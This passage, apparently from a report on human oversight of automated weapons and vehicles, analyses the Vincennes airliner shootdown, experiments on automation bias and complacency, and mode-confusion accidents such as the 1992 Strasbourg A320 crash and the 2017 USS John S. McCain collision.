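Rogers favored another explanation, involving the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first labeled the plane 4474. The frigate Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking it as 4131 and sharing its data over a radio link. At 10:48 the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British destroyer joined the link and gave the number 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number would then have seen the altitude and speed of the wrong plane.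 Ding argues that the system should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number automatically.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested this account. Dotterway plotted the altitudes, speeds and distances that the crew remembered against those on the tapes and ran regressions on both. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that she identified the second aircraft as a Navy A-6 attack jet from the carrier Forrestal and that this jet really was descending.

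The tapes provide some support for the idea that the crew read another aircraft's data. At 10:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but its speed was about 380. Confusing range with altitude would not explain the speeds they remembered.

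Wrong figures from the A-6 might have started the belief that the plane was descending, but they could hardly have sustained it. The coordinator, who made most of the false reports, remembered noticing the change of number when the plane was still more than 30 miles away. The system also dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up. By Fogarty's timeline, it was gone by about 10:53:45, roughly when the false reports to Rogers began.

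Fogarty argued that there was no mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't rebut Rogers's theory, which depends on the reuse of 4474. But Rogers had more to gain from this theory than anyone, and the work supporting it isn't independent of him. Dotterway relied partly on interviews with him, and Roberts, who praised her reconstruction as an example for future investigations, had supervised her thesis.

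### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked Navy medical experts for help. Based on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator, once convinced that the plane was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". The anti-air warfare coordinator was supposed to direct the ship's air defense, but Fogarty added that the first coordinator regarded this officer as weak and inexperienced and had in effect taken the lead himself.

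Rogers never accepted this. His memoir, which Roberts quotes, cites a Navy medical team that called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. Roberts takes this to be the team that had advised Fogarty, but it probably wasn't, because Fogarty signed his findings on 28 July and the team Rogers quotes left the ship on 7 August after a three-day visit. The team's objection assumes that these people made the same error independently. It is much weaker if one man announced a descent and the others came to remember one.

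Scenario fulfillment is a weak explanation by itself. It explains why the crew did not question a descent but not why they gave the particular figures they did, and an investigator could apply it to almost any mistaken belief. It is more useful for explaining why the crew did not catch an ordinary slip.

In October 1988 five psychologists, among them Richard Pew, Robert Helmreich and Richard Nisbett, testified to a House committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They blamed "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, which complex technology made worse. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted Nisbett as saying that errors like the crew's "can be anticipated" and that procedures could make them less likely or less serious. Pew told the committee that people are more likely to make errors when they have to switch tasks before finishing the first, which fits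 the crew's situation that morning. According to Ding, Pew also traced part of the problem to early in a weapon's design, when engineers decide what to automate before anyone has studied how operators will fit in.

The testimony shows that well-informed researchers found the errors unsurprising, but it adds no new evidence about what caused them, because the psychologists had worked from Fogarty's findings and his superiors' reviews. Roberts complains that Fogarty's guess about stress was being treated as fact by the time they repeated it, and that Congress then funded research into decisions under stress because of it. That research later produced experiments with better displays.

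### The case against the officers

Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. When parts of the inquiry leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors were blamed for misreading good data.

Rogers made several choices that no display forced on him. He pursued the gunboats, and his ship entered Iranian waters during the fight. In a 1992 Newsweek article that Roberts summarizes, two reporters portrayed him as overeager and quoted Navy men who called his ship a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble. Before reaching the Gulf, he had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left the post of anti-air warfare coordinator to a man who had not completed the formal qualification for it. Crist thought this arrangement was tactically sound but wrote that it removed a second check on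 what Rogers heard.

The officer beside him is even harder to defend. He told Rogers as a fact that the plane was diving toward the ship. Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout directly in front of this officer would have shown it was climbing. The officer said he had trusted the men reporting to him and had only a split second.

The strongest comparison is with the Sides, whose captain saw the same plane at the same time, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He reasoned that it would not pass close to his ship, that F-14s were poor at attacking ships, that it was giving off no fighter radar signals and that earlier flights had proved harmless. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Some of his crew recognized the first plane as a regular airline flight, and one of them remembered people yelling about a commercial aircraft just before the launch.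 The Sides had been under Rogers's tactical command for about three minutes, but its crew's view of the plane did not change his mind.

### The design reading's reply

The comparison with the Sides is less fair than it looks. The Sides wasn't in a gunfight, and the plane was flying past it while coming straight at the Vincennes. The captain of the Sides decided that the plane was harmless, which is different from recognizing it as an airliner. One of his officers had already ordered a fire-control radar to lock on to the plane.

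The design also made it hard for Rogers to check what he was told. He had the gunboats selected on his console, so to read the plane's altitude he would have had to stop watching the threat he considered most urgent. After visiting a mock-up of the ship's displays with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, Crowe recommended showing altitude on the large screens and giving the captain some way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Pentagon cleared the equipment and asked for a redesign in the same set of documents. These positions are consistent if "functioned as designed" means only that Aegis met its specification.

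Poor radio communication also contributed. The ship's challenges didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airline pilot, busy with his climb and with air traffic control, probably wasn't listening to the emergency channel. The crew couldn't easily call air traffic control either, because American ships in the Gulf each had only one suitable radio. They kept it on the emergency channel, and retuning it could take an hour.

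The button-pressing errors in the last minute can be blamed on either the officer or the console's design. While the plane closed from 20 miles to 10, one operator asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a guidance radar to it. The anti-air warfare coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. He was inexperienced, but the button sequence was also poorly designed if an officer could repeatedly get it wrong in an emergency.

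None of this excuses the officer who passed on the false report of a descent. The airman in Burma could not easily tell that his fuel selector had stopped between two tanks, whereas this officer had the correct altitude in front of him. Design is a convincing explanation for the mistaken F-14 identification and a plausible one for the captain's reliance on hearsay, but it is a weak explanation for this officer's failure to look at the altitude, and it does not explain the decision to chase the boats.

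### Would the right altitude have saved the plane?

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether the altitude reports were decisive in the decision to fire. Crowe thought it unlikely, since a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, an arrow showing that the plane was climbing would probably not have saved anyone, and the altitude display matters much less than its critics think.

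Rogers's conduct supports Crist a little. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited, partly because the plane was giving off no fighter signals, so he was still open to evidence that it was harmless. But the plane was getting closer and not responding to his warnings, and he testified that altitude was only one of many pieces of information.

Several other facts are still in dispute. Some of the crew believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14 before the supervisor saw the military code. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the operator there denied it. The recorders captured the ship's outside radio channels but not the crew's internal circuits, so there is no recording of what the coordinator said. The Aegis tapes recorded most operators' button presses, but not those of Rogers or the officer beside him, and they don't show whether either man ever had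 the airliner's altitude on his screen.

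## Why do people supervise automation badly?

People supervise automation badly because they are poor at watching for rare mistakes, and because automation deprives them of the practice and independent information they would need to catch one. Psychologists published this argument long before the Patriot accidents of 2003, which supports the claim that such errors were predictable. But their evidence came from industrial plants, cockpits and volunteers at desktop computers, so it is much better evidence for a general prediction than for a specific one about missile crews.

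### The leftover job

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten-step scale of automation, came to the idea of supervisory control through space flight. As Hawley and colleagues recount, communication with a distant spacecraft can be delayed by minutes or hours, so people on the ground can't steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and an onboard computer. He later listed the tasks left to the human supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong and learning from the result. During an engagement, an air-defense operator mostly monitors and intervenes.

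Paul Fitts and Alphonse Chapanis, psychologists who had studied cockpit errors at Wright Field, also influenced how designers divided work between people and machines. In 1951 Fitts listed what each does better and advised designers to assign tasks accordingly. By 1970 Chapanis favored giving the machine everything it could do. Hawley and colleagues object that this leaves people with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate. Operators may then have too much work, too little, or a set of unrelated tasks. Someone doing unrelated tasks has trouble learning how the whole system behaves, and so can't step in effectively when it fails.

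*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, mainly in industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, then relies on those same operators to handle the cases the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Meanwhile, the operators lose the practice they need for those cases. After months of watching a computer control a plant, someone who used to control it smoothly by hand may overcorrect and be unable to tell whether the plant or their own adjustment is causing the trouble. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

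Operators also need time to work out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must decide with very little information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to decide.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies going back to 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If these studies apply to missile crews, willpower can't produce the vigilance "at the proper time" that General Vane requested.

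Bainbridge's most serious objection is that when an organization installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, even an operator who never gets bored cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and may have no good basis for that judgment either.

Bainbridge's paper was an argument rather than an experiment, and parts of it fit air defense poorly. Patriot crews never had manual skill at intercepting ballistic missiles, so automation could not erode it. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual, so people don't always defer to machines. Her remarks on training fit much better. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence, which is close to what the Army's board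 said 20 years later about Patriot's "rote drills". She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### Missing what the machine misses

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined use of automation as an operator's choice to turn it on or off, and named three ways people go wrong with it. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse is automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it, which is nearly the same as Hawley's undisciplined automation. These terms are helpful because under them designers and managers share responsibility, and too little trust counts as a failure too.

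The best-known experiments on misuse come from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a simulated flight display. The participants kept a target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. The researchers told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

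In one experiment, a gauge drifted out of range 16 times in every ten-minute block, and a computer caught some of these faults. For half of the participants, it caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9 depending on the participant. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants with the inconsistent computer were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent computer caught far fewer. When the researchers turned the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes, those who had used the consistent computer improved but still did worse than the others.

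In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a larger version with 40 people, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. But people watched the gauges very well when that was their only task. This suggests that participants missed faults mainly because they had turned their attention to other work, not simply because watching was dull, and Patriot and Aegis crews usually have other work too.

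In the 1992 experiment, people clearly supervised worse when the computer's performance was consistent, and a missile system that makes the same rare mistake year after year is very consistent. The experiment doesn't support the claim that operators grow careless as machines get better, though people often cite this research as evidence for it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw that conclusion in *What is Human in Judgment?* from a review of similar studies. Participants whose computer always caught 14 faults did not differ significantly from those whose computer always caught nine, although with only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

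In a separate experiment for the same report, participants took a task back from the computer after ten minutes and showed no lasting loss of performance. This is weak evidence against Bainbridge's view, but she was concerned with skills that decay over months or years.

### Following wrong advice

The participants in these experiments failed to act because the computer gave no warning, which psychologists call an error of omission. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado made an error of commission by acting on incorrect information from the computer. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed more events than people with no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted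 them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, later studied a decision closer to the one an air-defense crew makes. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

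People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the recommendation came from an AI, people with the least AI knowledge and experience switched 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

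But switching isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone that inaccurate has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about when people rely on advice than about when they rely on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the rate was about 8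 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they overtrust them. This is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent would mean that people rejected nearly all of its correct advice. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it when the AI agreed.

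Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a real case of such distrust, writing that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry doesn't support that description. Aegis had the plane's altitude right, and the officers apparently overlooked that reading rather than rejecting it.

### How many false alarms get through?

An example with invented numbers shows why an operator's lapses matter even when the computer is very accurate. Suppose a battery's radar picks up 10 enemy missiles and 990 friendly aircraft during a campaign. The computer recognizes every missile but also labels 0.5 percent of the friendly aircraft as missiles.

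Suppose a battery's computer correctly identifies 10 missiles but mistakes half a percent of 990 friendly aircraft, or about 5, for missiles. The crew then see 15 missile alarms, a third of them false. A crew who know only that the computer is right about 99.5 percent of friendly aircraft will trust an alarm much more than they should. If the operator catches 60 percent of the false alarms, that stops three of the five, and the battery still fires at two friendly aircraft.

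A more suspicious operator can catch more false alarms but will also let some real missiles through. If the operator dismisses a tenth of the genuine alarms, one of the ten missiles gets through, and it may kill more people than were aboard the two aircraft.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of friendly traffic to missiles, which was far higher in the 2003 war than in this example.

### When a second check adds little

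The chance that a computer and its operator are both wrong is the chance that the computer is wrong times the chance that the operator is wrong *when the computer is wrong*. People often defend human supervision by multiplying the two overall error rates instead. If the computer is wrong about one aircraft in 200 and the operator about one in 50, this method predicts that both will be wrong about only one in 10,000. That is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the computer is wrong than when it is right.

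An operator who judges by the computer's own display usually fails this test, because the display contains the computer's error. In the next table, which continues the invented example, the computer mislabels 0.5 percent of 990 friendly aircraft.

| How the operator checks an alarm | Chance of repeating the computer's error | Friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Uses separate evidence, with independent errors | 2% | 0.1 |
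| Reads the computer's display and catches 60% of false alarms | 40% | 2 |
| Approves every alarm | 100% | 5 |

The operator in the second row prevents most of the accidents, so the check is worth having. But the operator still misses 20 times as many errors as the multiplication predicted.

A display may contain evidence that is partly independent of the system's label. The speed reading that the crew near Karbala had no time to check would have exposed a wrong label on a real jet, but perhaps not a phantom of the kind Postol described. The other Patriot sites could offer little independent confirmation because they used the same kind of radar and software. An IFF reply, a flight schedule or a call to another service would have given the crew information that their own radar could not provide.

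On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew could have checked one another's claims against the machine's altitude readout, which did not depend on what anyone was shouting.

An experiment with doctors suggests how much separate information matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with background information about the patient. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the background information did. The AI had examined the same X-rays as the radiologists, whereas the background information added facts that weren't in the X-rays. The radiologists may also have used good predictions badly, so the experiment doesn't prove that independent information made the difference.

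People may also put less effort into forming their own judgment. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants worked less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. An operator who did the same would be least likely to catch the computer's confident errors. But the same participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment.

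### From the laboratory to the control van

None of these experiments resembles a Patriot unit at war. The participants risked nothing by being wrong, had no commander or crew to consult, and had learned their task that day. In Parasuraman's 1992 experiment, the computer missed at least two faults every ten minutes. Real operators may go weeks without seeing an error, so the experiments could well understate how hard it is to stay alert. But a soldier who fears being killed, or killing an ally, has much more reason to pay attention than a volunteer watching a simulated gauge.

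Cars provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but requires the driver to keep watching. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, about trying it. He surely knew the system's limits better than most customers did, yet he became so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in "emails or calls". US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part, and judged that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

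Researchers disagree about whether training helps. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts are in principle as prone to these errors as beginners, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The West Point results are more hopeful, but they don't show that training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and did much better in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove what made the cadets different.

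There is better evidence that accountability helps. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This counts against blaming only the design, because it means operators have some control over how carefully they check. But what they have to answer for matters. The Army had taught Patriot crews to engage early, and a crew that expects blame mainly for letting a missile through has a reason to check less.

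Soldiers who use Patriot consider an incomplete understanding of how the system works a bigger problem than automation bias. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Incomplete understanding averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest score. The warrant officers who specialize in the system worried more about automation bias than the others did.

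The rankings record opinions, and people who accept a computer's output too easily may be slow to notice that they do. The two problems also overlap, because a soldier who has never learned which friendly aircraft the computer tends to mistake for missiles has little reason to question a particular alarm, however alert he is.

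## What is mode confusion, and how has it caused accidents?

Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in. A mode is a setting that changes what the controls do or what the displays mean, so an action that would be right in one mode can have the wrong effect in another. For example, the same key types a different character when caps lock is on. If Hawley is right about the 2003 order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready, the tactical director who gave it made this kind of mistake.

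According to the textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of how the system is set and a system that interprets the same input differently depending on that setting, so it is neither simply human error nor machine failure.

### One lever, two effects

For example, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe what happens when the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 takes off using the autothrottle, a computer that moves the throttle levers.

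| Speed on the runway | What the autothrottle does | What happens if the pilot pulls the levers back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 knots | Drives the levers to takeoff power | They move forward again unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle |
| 64 knots and above | Leaves the levers where they are | They stay back |

A pilot who thinks of these two machine states, A and B, simply as "takeoff" has merged them. People merge states all the time because nobody could keep track of every state of a modern computer. If f(s, x) is what the machine does in state s when the user gives it input x, then the user can safely treat A and B as one state only if, for every input x, f(A, x) and f(B, x) are the same or differ in ways that will never matter to the user. This condition fails when the input is pulling the levers back. The machine also moves from A to B on its own, so the pilot may not notice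 the change.

Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and his colleagues developed a way to search for such cases before anyone builds the system. They draw one chart of the machine's states and another of the states in the user's mental model, combine the two, and look for combinations that should never occur. In the takeoff example, one such combination occurs when the machine is in state A but the pilot believes the levers will stay back. A program called a model checker can automate this kind of search by working through every state a design can reach. When it finds a bad combination, it prints the steps that led to it.

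The method depends on knowing what users believe, which is difficult. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT reduces this difficulty by checking the software's specification for features that studies of pilots have linked to confusion, such as mode changes that nobody commanded. In the group's paper *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues complain that designers concentrate on turning inputs into the right outputs and seldom ask how the software will look to its users. More recently, in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted a general hazard analysis method to systems that people and computers control together.

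In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) searched a specification for a system with a human driver. They found 23 transitions at which the specification allowed more than one behavior, all caused by three ambiguities. At about 52 other transitions, by their criteria, the interface did not make the system's state clear to the driver.

### What airline pilots did not know

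Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied what pilots believed about the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the plane were still surprised by its automation. About 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. He summed up pilots' most common questions about the automation as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

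To find out what lay behind these answers, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied with descriptions of particular incidents. In 28 reports, the system had changed modes without a command from the crew. Most often, the plane's speed was drifting out of range, so the system stopped holding the rate of climb or descent that the pilot had chosen. The plane could then climb or descend at a very different rate.

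On instructions from air traffic control, one crew had leveled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they had not entered the new altitude in the computer. At the point where the plane should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then put the plane into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Researchers call this an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

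Another 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected. The airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry formatted correctly for one could be wrong for another. For a pilot moving between planes, the software version has the same effect as a mode, though it is not usually called one.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the plane, and saw much the same difficulties. They then asked 20 pilots to fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the plane in regular service and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most made mistakes on tasks that required them to understand or predict what the automation would do.

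Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the throttles back and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the 16 realized their omission when the researchers asked about it directly. Later, the researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode once the plane had locked on to the runway's radio beams, as a pilot might have to do if a controller suddenly ordered a turn. Only three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none.

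The numbers probably overstate how often pilots get into trouble. Only 15 percent of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those who had run into trouble had more reason to reply. In the simulator, the pilots described an abandoned takeoff but did not perform one, and two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods acknowledge that pilots usually cope with complicated situations by switching to simpler modes. Sarter and Woods blame both the displays, for giving weak feedback about what the system was doing, and the training, for teaching pilots recipes without explaining how the system worked as a whole.

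An error that pilots can usually work around is more dangerous near the ground. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the plane entered a mode called "open descent" that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did this without knowing he was that close to the target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

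### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg began its final descent about 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the airport. It hit a mountain about a minute later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) contains the findings of the French commission that investigated the crash.

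The A320's pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. They set either one with the same knob and read it in the same window. The captain had correctly worked out that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees.

| Mode | Number in the window | Meaning | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | 3.3 degrees downward | About 800 feet per minute |
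| Vertical speed | -33 | 3,300 feet per minute downward | 3,300 feet per minute |

A plane's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 140 knots, a plausible speed for the last part of an approach, a plane covers about 14,200 feet of ground per minute. On a 3.3-degree descent, where the tangent is 0.0577, it should lose about 820 feet per minute, close to the commission's figure of 800. The Air Inter plane came down about four times as fast.

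The Air Inter A320 began its descent at about 5,000 feet and hit the mountain 58 seconds later, at 2,620 feet. At 800 feet per minute, it would have been at about 4,200 feet by then, close to the 4,300 feet that RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives as the normal altitude at that point.

The decimal point was the main difference between the two numbers. Small letters by the window indicated the mode, but the digits were three times as large. The button for changing modes was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob, while an identical button right beside the knob switched the altitude display from feet to meters. The mode button also changed how the plane was steered, switching between vertical speed with compass heading and flight path angle with track over the ground. Controllers had been giving the crew headings to fly, so the captain had a good reason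 to stay in heading mode, which also kept the plane in vertical speed mode.

The commission could not establish what happened, but it judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain thought he had selected the angle mode but had forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button. In the other, he knew the plane was in vertical speed mode but, without thinking, dialed in the digits he remembered from his briefing. The commission considered a malfunction of the control panel possible but not very probable.

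Only the first explanation is mode confusion in the strict sense. In the second, the captain was right about the mode but had the wrong number. Either way, the window showed two familiar digits that gave him little reason to look again. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page on the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, the display was later changed to read "-3300". The longer number would have made either mistake easier to catch.

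Records of other flights support the idea that somebody made a mistake with the panel. From reported incidents, the commission estimated that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, A320 crews confused the modes and didn't notice for some time. At that rate, there would have been about 14 such mix-ups in the 1.4 million hours that the world's A320s had flown by the end of 1992. The relevant fault in the panel was about ten times rarer. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they make confusion a more likely cause than a fault, even without the evidence from this flight.

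How much the design contributed is less clear. In its analysis, the commission wrote that it was "totally unable" to demonstrate a direct, one-to-one link between the layout and the accident. But in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, it wrote that parts of the design "did represent a contributory factor". The two statements are compatible if the design made the error more likely without being enough to cause it.

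The crew also had several chances to notice the descent. The vertical speed indicator was amber for about the last 40 seconds before impact. The pilots were supposed to compare their height with the chart nine miles from the beacon, and there is no sign that they did. The captain saw that the plane was speeding up and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. He had 162 hours on the A320 and his copilot about 61, and the commission found that they communicated badly. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with an alarm that warns of approaching ground. It is hard to call this an automation surprise, because the crew apparently never realized the plane was doing anything strange.

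### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

Early on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in a busy shipping lane near Singapore. The crew were transferring control of the ship's thrust from one bridge station to another, and unintentionally transferred steering control too. The helmsman thought he had lost steering. While the crew tried to regain control, the ship turned left into the tanker's path. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists ten dead, 48 injured and more than $223 million in damage.

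The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the steering had worked throughout. Its summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, explains that the accidental transfer was possible because the system was in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard against it. The left and right throttles were also set differently, so the engines pushed the ship unevenly, and sailors at an emergency steering station briefly turned the rudder to the left.

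A failed rudder and a rudder under another station's control seem the same to a helmsman turning the wheel, because the ship does not respond in either case. If the rudder has failed, the crew need another way to steer, but if another station has control, somebody only has to take it back. The backup mode was a separate problem because it made it easier for the crew to transfer the steering by mistake.

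The safety board concluded in finding 23, reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker, that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". But the title of the board's summary shows that it did not give the design the most weight. The board also criticized the decision to rearrange the controls while so close to other ships.

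The Navy at first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* reports that its investigation stressed the software's flawless performance, much as the Vincennes inquiry had cleared Aegis. The Navy's own review was more critical of designers, on the grounds that they tend to add automation without considering how it affects operators trained on older equipment. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that the Navy is to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones. A sailor can see or feel that two levers are in different positions, so this should help with mismatched thrust, but by itself it would not address an accidental transfer of steering.

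gCaptain reported after the collision that the bridge system had operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to make do with it. This could mean that a competent crew could manage the system, or that the design was a latent condition that could cause an accident when a crew had not learned the workarounds. The safety record fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require counting smaller mistakes on similar ships.

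### A battery change in Afghanistan, 2001

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a satellite-guided bomb on a position held by US special forces and their Afghan allies near Kandahar, killing three American soldiers and several Afghans. According to press accounts the following year, an air controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban target. He then changed the battery, and when the receiver restarted, it reportedly displayed its own position. The controller passed those coordinates to the bomber.

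If this account is right, the same screen showed the target's coordinates before the battery change and the receiver's own coordinates after it. Both were valid, and the receiver was working normally. Restarting at its own position is sensible for a device that people mainly use to find out where they are, but very dangerous for one that they also use to direct bombs. The evidence here is much thinner than for Strasbourg or the McCain, since it depends on news reports rather than a full published inquiry. The controller could also have compared the coordinates with his own position before sending them, although he was in the middle of a battle.

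### An explanation or a label?

The term "mode confusion" can explain less about these accidents than it seems to. Once investigators know that a helmsman thought his steering had failed when control had only moved to another station, the term just classifies his mistake. It can also be applied too broadly, because almost any error with a computer involves a false belief about what the computer is doing. And it does not explain why one crew crashed when many others used the same equipment safely. To explain that in the Strasbourg crash, investigators had to look at the late change of plan, the pilots' inexperience with the plane and how little they told each other.

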